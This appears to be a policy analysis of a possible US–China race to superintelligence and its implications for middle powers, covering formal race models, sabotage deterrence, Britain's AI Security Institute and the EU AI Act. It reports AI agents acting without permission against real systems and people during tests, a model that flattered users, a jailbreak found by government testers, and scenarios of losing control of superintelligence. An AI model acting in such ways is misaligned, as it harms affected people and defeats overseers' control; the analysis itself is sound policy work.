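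Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and make sure it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the wider summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

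The most concrete result came the day after the meeting, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would make an accidental war a little less likely if both armies kept to it, but it doesn't limit how capable a model either country may build.

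The dialogue is weak evidence against a race to superintelligence, because governments can talk about accidents while racing. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. A limit on training, or an agreement to let inspectors into data centres, would be strong evidence, but none of the terms announced by late November went that far. Beijing's willingness to discuss the risks with its main rival is slightly easier to explain if Xi isn't trying to win a secret race.

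### What foreign-policy experts expect by 2035

Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report a survey that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026. CFR asked respondents how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and how compatible the world's AI rules would be. It didn't ask whether the United States and China were racing to superintelligence.

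CFR emailed a survey to its own members and those of a network of foreign-policy institutes. It got 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Respondents answered the first question by moving a slider between two or three capable actors at one end and dozens at the other. For the second, the slider ran from common rules with enforcement to a separate framework for each major country.

| Question | Result |
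|---|---|
| Who can build frontier AI in 2035 | 46% expect it to stay concentrated, 54% expect it to spread |
| Coherence of AI rules in 2035, where 100 means fully coherent | Mean 32, median 29; more than 80% answered below 50 |
| Effect of a US–China conflict on frontier AI | 53% say it would concentrate capabilities further |
| Effect of a US–China conflict on AI rules | 53% say it would fragment them |

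Respondents split almost evenly on the first question, but most held strong opinions. Only 10% put the slider near the middle, and the rest gathered towards the two ends. Age accounts for part of the disagreement. Of those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, against 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those 65 and over. The oldest group was also the largest, and excluding it reverses the overall result, with about 57% of the other two groups expecting concentration.

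Brandt and Segal say the survey shows what experts expect and doesn't represent the wider population. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84% lived in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Only 39% rated their knowledge of AI technology as four or five out of five. The survey is therefore better evidence of what the American foreign-policy establishment thinks than of what Beijing intends. It also closed three months before the dialogue began.

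Two of the survey's findings still matter for middle powers. More than half of respondents thought frontier AI was likely to spread to dozens of actors. Many of those actors would have to be middle powers, a future that South Korea and France are funding. Respondents also thought a binding multilateral agreement was most likely to grow out of a deal between Washington and Beijing.

### What follows for middle powers

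If the two governments are racing to superintelligence, middle powers' access to advanced AI will get worse as the racers get closer to it, and the next order like June's might last longer than 19 days. Beijing would also have good reason to stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights, which would take away middle powers' free fallback. Both sides would put more pressure on the Netherlands and other countries that supply them, though these suppliers would also have more bargaining power until one side won. Persuading Washington and Beijing to stop racing would then be worth more to a middle power than almost anything it could build.

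If the race between states is mostly rhetoric, middle powers have more time and more choices. Germany could require safety tests from any company that wants German customers, without worrying that this would let China dominate the world. Governments could buy AI from whichever supplier was cheaper, and could justify turning down a $500bn laboratory. They would still have to worry about superintelligence, because American companies are trying to build it regardless of what Xi wants. They would also have a reason to be careful about how they describe their own plans, because a US ally that justifies its AI budget by a race to superintelligence gives Chinese officials another sign that they should join it.

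Middle powers face some harms whether or not the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. The rule of 16 November requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but exempts companies with their headquarters in the United States. A Malaysian firm building its own data centre now has to apply to Washington, while an American competitor building in Malaysia does not. Ordinary competition for economic and military advantage is enough to explain the rule.

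Middle powers can act before settling the argument about intentions, and they can watch for changes that would be hard to hide. A Chinese order moving the country's best chips into one project would be strong evidence of a race, and so would a US government takeover of a frontier laboratory. More than 60% of CFR's respondents said that nationalising a laboratory would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands. An end to free Chinese models would be harder to interpret, because the developers might just want revenue. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks China has already begun to make money from the dependence those models created.

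## Whether racing makes advanced AI more dangerous

American companies are trying to build superintelligence quickly, whatever Washington and Beijing intend. Many researchers expect the hurry itself to cause harm through a race dynamic, in which each developer moves faster and takes less care for fear that a rival will get ahead. A middle power that built a frontier model would be another competitor. Formal models of such races show what the added harm would depend on, but they can't predict how large it would be.

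### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the standard model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

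A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks, so when µ is large, a weak team can't gain much by dropping its precautions.

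Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team's expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and then it has only added ε to the risk of disaster, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss at *s* = µ/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1.

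If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because if it were any more cautious, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster.

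| What teams know | Risk if µ is small | Risk if µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(*en*), for µ < *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n*+1)(*en*−*e*+1)], for µ < *en*−*e*+1 | (*en*−*e*+1)ⁿ/[(*n*+1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n*+1)], for µ < *e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n*+1)] + (µ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ] |

With µ = 2 and full hostility, two teams that know nothing choose *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk. Adding a third team lowers *s* to 2/3 and raises the risk to 33%. The next table gives the results for all three cases, and for teams half as hostile.

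| What teams know (µ = 2) | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Three teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Three teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 23% | 32% |

More hostility raises the risk in every case, except where teams know nothing and µ is large enough to keep them fully safe.

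An extra team always raises the risk when capabilities are public. When teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, an extra team raises the risk if µ is less than *e* times the new number of teams. When each team knows only its own capability, going from two fully hostile teams to three raises the risk if µ is below about 5.1 and lowers it if µ is higher. For half-hostile teams, the boundary is about 2.7. The risk can fall because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against two others than against one.

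The race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. Once teams know their own, learning the others' does not reduce the risk if they are fully hostile, and increases it if µ is also above 1. It reduces the risk if *e* is below 1 and µ is smaller than *e*, because a leader that can see it is well ahead then takes more care.

### What a new entrant would change

Frontier developers publish benchmark scores with each release, so the case where capabilities are public is probably the closest to today's situation, although companies also have models that outsiders haven't seen. In this case, the leader responds only to the team in second place. Suppose every team is fully hostile to the others, the leader has a capability of 1.6, and the next team has 1.0. The lead is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. An entrant at 0.5 doesn't change the risk, but one at 1.3 halves the lead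 and raises the risk to 70%. An entrant at 1.7 wins the race with a lead of only 0.1, so the risk is 90%. To make the race safer, an entrant would have to finish far ahead of everyone else, which no middle power is likely to do.

South Korea's contest and Mistral therefore add almost nothing to this kind of risk, because their models are too far behind to give Anthropic a reason to skip a test. Leicht's $500bn laboratory could add to the risk only if it succeeded.

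How much danger another competitor would add depends on whether the race is between companies or countries. In July 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index, so the leading company has almost no lead to lose, and another competitor can't make it much more reckless. If the race is between countries, the United States leads China by about six months, and an allied laboratory three months behind the United States would halve that lead.

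The danger a new entrant adds also depends on how hostile it is to the other teams. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same hostility. If teams can differ, the same reasoning limits the leader's safety to the smallest value of Δ/*e* (the capability gap divided by hostility) among its rivals. A fully hostile rival 0.6 behind sets that limit at 0.6. Adding an ally that is only 0.3 behind but half as hostile leaves the limit unchanged, because its value is also 0.6. A joint European and Canadian laboratory could therefore be fairly harmless if it would much rather lose to an American company than see a disaster, but it might not be if it needed to win customers from that company to survive.

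Supporters of such a laboratory can reply that a second capable democratic developer would stop one government or company from becoming too powerful. This argument is serious, but it doesn't fit well with the model, in which the winner takes everything. In such a race, an extra entrant can change who dominates without preventing domination. It can spread power only if several developers can stay near the frontier for a long time, and a company that expects to survive second place has less reason to cut corners. An extra entrant therefore tends to be most dangerous when the winner takes everything, which is also when it does the least to spread power.

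In between, a government has to weigh one risk against the other. Suppose the entrant raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 15%, and lowers the chance that a safe outcome leaves one state dominant from 50% to 20%. If a disaster is worth 0 and a future of shared power is worth 1, the entrant is worthwhile if a future under one dominant state is worth less than about 0.82. On these invented figures, even a mild dislike of domination would justify it. Lowering the chance of domination is harder than raising the risk of disaster, because the laboratory would have to keep up for years.

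### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, racing is self-defeating, for three reasons.

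The race could start a war. If China thought an American project would make Chinese nuclear weapons useless, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States could try to hide its project, but one that large would be unlikely to stay secret. China could also hold back because it expected to win, but that would imply a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

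The winner could also lose control of the system it built. A system that can defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. To give one state that advantage, it would have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave engineers little time to develop new methods of control.

Finally, a few people would control the system, and they could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one. They would have built it in a hurry and in secret, with no public say. An American victory might therefore end American democracy, which is a risk for allies who plan to rely on the United States.

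If these dangers are real, the choice between racing and restraint looks like what game theorists call a trust dilemma. The table shows one state's payoffs, using Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still make restraint the better choice.

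If racing against a restrained rival were worth 12 instead of 2, a state would race no matter what it expected its rival to do, and each would end up with 1 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term that a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon uses in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the reasoning that leads people to see the race this way: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button".

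The 11% figure shouldn't carry much weight, since nobody has measured any of these payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would show restraint.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be before a state preferred to stop racing. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the mathematics is easy to check.

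Two states each choose to pause or to race. A state that races has a better chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, so *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control is worth −*C* to both states. The variable σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins.

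Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = 0.15/σ. If the rival pauses, the state does best to pause as well when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*))*q*/0.15 − 1.

If the rival races, it does best to pause only when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(exp(*B*) − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1).

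| Leader's advantage in capability | Both race if *C* is below | Between the two values | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | The leader pauses and the follower races | 3.6 |

With *W* = 1, defeat is worth 0. A government that considers loss of control as bad as defeat has *C* = 0, and it races in every row. A moratorium between equals holds only if both governments consider loss of control worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. Katzke and Futerman's realist governments consider loss of control and defeat equally bad, so they would race in this model. The trust dilemma therefore depends heavily on two dangers that Roussel and colleagues leave out, war and domestic tyranny, which make victory itself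 worth less.

A moratorium becomes easier if the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, because equally matched rivals can then agree to pause once *C* passes 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect. A credible American promise not to use superintelligence against other countries, like the one Forethought wants allies to demand, would also help by reducing *W*. But if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold for *C* rises to 2.9.

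Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see the loss of control as worse, and they cite opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This is better evidence of what voters and researchers think than of what presidents think, and in September 2026 Trump was still refusing to slow down AI development.

Their states choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously, and the danger begins when the better model passes a safety threshold. Each further advance adds to the danger, but usually by less than the one before. Two equally advanced firms both pause if they are just past the threshold but race if they are further past it, presumably because another advance then adds little to the risk. If this is right, a pause becomes harder to arrange with each year of delay.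 In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman fear that rivals will attack a superintelligence project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the same threat could keep the peace. Any state that sees a rival close to dominance, or close to losing control of its AI, has reason to stop it and fairly cheap ways to do so. The state can bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack a data centre's cooling system or, at worst, bomb the building. Burying the largest data centres to protect them would add years to construction and cost several hundred billion dollars. A government that expects such attacks won't begin the project. *Superintelligence Strategy*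 calls this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They worry about racing, and consider loss of control likely if AI systems take over AI research completely and at full speed. But they expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because armies want the same abilities that would trigger a pause, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Sabotage needs no treaty, and could hold everyone back until governments agreed to inspections that made it unnecessary.

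But deterrence only works if leaders believe the threat in time. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They add that a government might take that risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. Deterrence would then start to work when a mistake was most dangerous.

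Middle powers could have targets on their territory even if they built no advanced AI themselves. A data centre in Norway or the UAE would become one if it trained an American company's best model. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting such data centres far from cities, and Narvik meets that standard better than most places. A joint European laboratory would risk sabotage by Russia as well as China, and it would become a more attractive target as it approached the frontier.

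### Kreps's case for moving faster

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that slow development could be more dangerous than fast development. She argues that states go to war partly because they misjudge each other, and that they misjudge most when a new weapon's power is unclear. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and intentions, and they went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is even harder to assess, because inspectors can't measure progress in a company's code the way they can count missiles. A long wait for AGI would therefore prolong the period in which states are likely to misjudge each other.

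AGI itself might then help prevent war. Kreps describes it as a tool for forecasting how a crisis would develop. A president considering a blockade could use it to predict how the other side would probably interpret the move and respond. If both sides' systems produced similar forecasts, the two would be less likely to end up in a war neither wanted.

Much of this is persuasive, but it supports openness more clearly than speed. Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can see roughly how capable each model is and how much compute went into it. She admits that a state may hide this information if it expects to gain from secrecy, and a race gives every state more reason to hide it. She also assumed, in 2025, that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a race would shorten the period of guesswork by far less.

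Her argument also conflicts with Armstrong's model, in which knowing everyone's capabilities generally raises the risk. Both could be right, because she is worried about war and he is worried about accidents. A government that published its laboratories' progress might make an attack less likely while encouraging the laboratories to cut corners on safety.

### Losing to an authoritarian rival

Some people accept that racing is dangerous and would race anyway. Dictatorships have ended because rulers died, armies changed sides or foreign powers invaded. A dictatorship with superintelligence could watch everyone, replace disloyal soldiers with machines and defeat any invader, so it might never end. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is about as bad as extinction will accept a considerable risk of extinction to avoid such a dictatorship. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government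 with this view sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back, so it chooses to build.

Armstrong's formula supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead leaves time for safety. When the teams are fully hostile, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%.

But speeding up lengthens a lead only if the rival doesn't speed up too. And no American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down, because each also competes with other American companies. A company six months ahead of DeepSeek may be three weeks ahead of another company in San Francisco, and would lose first place if it paused for two months. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner also assumes China won't attack first and that the US government will care about safety once it is ahead.

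The argument against pausing is strongest when a country would pause alone. If the pause also bound China, the argument would hold only if China could cheat without anyone noticing, so the dispute is partly about whether inspections would catch cheating.

How much risk people will accept depends partly on their values. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials who think that way could tolerate a double-digit chance of disaster. During the Second World War, by contrast, when some scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, which is 1/50,000 of the 15% in Roussel's model.

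### Which assumptions have been tested

The best-tested assumption is that competition makes developers less careful. Miles Brundage warns against unbridled competition in another essay in the RAND collection. He observes that by 2025 companies were giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but companies were also releasing models with faults they could easily have found. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. He adds that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. The training pauses of 2026 are evidence against this assumption, since both companies stopped some work while competing hard.

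*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which players choose safe or unsafe development each round. Unsafe choices bring faster progress towards a prize of 100, but each one raises the chance of a setback for whoever finishes first. People played in varied ways, while leading language models tended towards extreme strategies. This is a slight reason to doubt race models in which all players reason alike, and a stronger reason not to let AI advise governments on such choices. The experiment is weak evidence of how a president would behave with millions of lives at stake.

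Every argument for or against racing depends most on whether the first superintelligence would give its owner control of the world, and nobody can test this. James Fearon, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues collection, doubts it would. He argues that a state could protect its nuclear weapons with decoys, random movements and computers that aren't connected to any network, and that the attacker could never rehearse a strike that had to succeed completely the first time. If he is right, *W* is well below 1 for countries with a nuclear arsenal, including France and Britain. South Korea and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons, would still depend on American protection.

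Researchers also disagree about inspections, even when they start from the same theory. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe hold that arms control works when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and the technology isn't used throughout the economy. In the RAND collection, they conclude that AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman apply the same test to superintelligence alone and conclude that it meets both, because only a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train such a system on fewer chips or across many sites.

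For a middle power that wants guidance, the biggest weakness of these models is that they have only two players. Roussel's model has two states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also models the race to AGI, has two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but they haven't modelled this. Nobody seems to have modelled an entrant that, like a European laboratory, would be friendly to one leader and wary of the other.

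A government could learn something about the first assumption by recording how long outside testers had with each new model and how close the nearest competitor was. Records from a few dozen releases would show whether companies test less when a competitor is about to overtake them.

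## Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU AI Act as safety strategies

Britain already tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which has expert staff but no legal power over the companies whose models it examines. The European Union legally requires companies to meet safety duties if they sell advanced models in its market. Neither Britain nor the EU controls a frontier laboratory, so both strategies work only if they change what companies elsewhere do.

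### The institute's money and powers

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of its AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute was needed because developers were learning to build powerful systems faster than anyone was learning to make them safe, and governments first had to understand what those systems could do. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) renamed it the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

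Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100m of public money. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly £66m a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120m (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The new money, about $160m, is less than 5% of what South Korea plans to invest in its frontier programme, so a middle power can afford this strategy even if it can't afford to build a competitive model.

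The institute is a research organisation inside DSIT and has no statute of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it can't compel a company to share a model and that only legislation could change this. It relies on voluntary agreements under which the main developers give it models before release. The developers get free testing from experts in weapons and hacking, and they can leave the agreements at any time.

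### What the tests found

The AI Security Institute measures a model's hacking ability by the length of task it can finish on its own, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reported that this length was doubling every few months on the institute's own set of narrow cyber tasks, and that the doubling had sped up. For METR's general tasks, the post put the doubling time at 4.2 months, using the length at which models succeed 80% of the time. At that rate, the tasks models can finish get about seven times longer in a year. Narrow tasks test separate skills, so the result doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

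The second evaluation was less planned. In July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests of their abilities. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten test runs. Months earlier, ministers had announced in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

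The nineteen events in ten runs show that a testing body can cause accidents, though one can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs went smoothly. A government that wants to copy the institute needs secure computers as well as good researchers.

### Effects on safeguards and releases

Companies have changed safeguards because of the institute's work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute's reports had led to some fixes in its products, and Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request. Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative.

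The institute's findings have not delayed or stopped a release in any publicly documented case. A company might have delayed one quietly, but the institute could not have ordered it to. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, got Claude Fable off the market within hours in June 2026.

The institute has had a more visible effect on its own government. On 29 November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI systems that build their successors, in a letter the institute published (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the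 next day and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

He has not given the institute power over developers. In October his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but most of the measures Narayan announced were only under consideration. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

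### Access on American terms

The institute's agreements with developers didn't stop it losing access to new American models in September 2026, when the White House asked to review them first. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 only twelve weeks apart, so a delay of that length can take up about a fifth of the time before a model's successor arrives. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from the institute. He also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be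 "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on privileged access. It could help British companies that test AI, and set the standard that testers of hospital or power-grid software must meet. It could also work on ways to verify what a developer is doing without relying on its word. This work would still be useful if Washington cut off privileged access again, but Britain would learn much less from it about the newest models, which are the main reason for having an institute.

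### The network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like Britain's, often with British help. They belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025, members jointly tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity threats, according to the AI Security Institute. Joint tests can show whether a result depends on one team's methods. Several national institutes, including the American one, also use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

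Interest in the network grew in April 2026, when the institute showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, and promised guidance on testing models at the network's July meeting (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Testing methods are easier to share than access to models, because each company decides which governments may test its unreleased systems. An institute in Nairobi could have the same testing software as London's and still have to wait for the public release.

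The International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do and what could go wrong, reaches countries that have no institute of their own. The 30 nations at Bletchley Park agreed to support it. Britain commissioned it and placed its secretariat in the AI Security Institute, as DSIT explained in a letter to Parliament. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in early 2025 and a second in 2026.

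The report summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments. It gives officials a common vocabulary, and Schwab and colleagues based their definition of loss of control partly on it. There is no good evidence that it has made any developer more careful, though such an effect would be hard to trace.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. (Some open models are exempt from part of this.)

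The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. If Mistral Large 4 took about 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, these duties also apply to Mistral, Europe's leading developer.

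A 2025 code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. Its chapter on safety and security covers risks such as major accidents, help with biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Schwab and colleagues stress that the code binds only its signatories. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend it to everyone, and no official technical standard for these models exists yet. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can argue that it complies by other means.

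On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a developer to fix a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

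For a company with Anthropic's mid-2026 revenue of $65bn a year, a 3% fine would be almost $2bn, or eleven days' revenue. The actual maximum would be lower at first, because it depends on the previous year's turnover and Anthropic has grown very quickly. After four months, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model developer or ordered a model off the market. That doesn't show much yet, because EU investigations of technology companies usually take years.

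The Act has a gap similar to the institute's because it mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 for American organisations, so the Commission would probably struggle to demand a test of it. A company is most likely to keep a model in its home country when the model is dangerous, which is also when a foreign regulator would most like to examine it.

### When a rule for one market changes a product everywhere

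EU rules sometimes change products worldwide, which people call the Brussels effect. It happens when a company wants to stay in the European market and finds it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere than to run two versions of its product.

Suppose that applying an EU safeguard to customers outside Europe would cost a developer €150m, because some of them would switch to a less cautious competitor. The developer will make a separate European version if that costs €20m, but will give every customer the safeguard if a separate version costs €300m. If even the cheaper option costs more than the developer earns in Europe, it will leave the European market.

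The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, worked partly because it was expensive for companies to run separate data systems. Once they had rebuilt the way they collected and stored data, they gained little by keeping a weaker system for other countries. Schwab and colleagues cite a researcher named Christoph, who argues that AI is different because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the full risk assessment, which costs very little once it is written. They also report Iradukunda's opposing view that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customising it for each market would be too expensive.

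Each argument holds for some measures. If a developer removes instructions for making pathogens from its training data, every user gets the safer model, because training a second model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But many safeguards are separate classifiers that screen requests, and a company could switch these on for Europe alone. Paperwork is the easiest measure to confine to one market, though it can still help everyone if the company discovers a danger while writing it.

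The clearest recent example of one government changing a model everywhere is the US order in June, after which Fable returned with a new classifier for users worldwide. The European Commission has never done anything comparable to a frontier model, and it would have to expect US retaliation if it tried.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most middle powers haven't gone as far as the EU. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026 they read the original laws, guidance and strategies, and sorted the relevant provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a country as having no provisions in an area only after a complete search, and outside experts checked the results for each country.

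| What Schwab and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Jurisdictions active in at least three of the four areas | 16 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with some provision in all four areas | 11 of 20 |
| Jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area | 5 of 20 |
| Provisions that are in binding law | 22% |
| Documents that define general-purpose AI or something equivalent | 42 of 101 |
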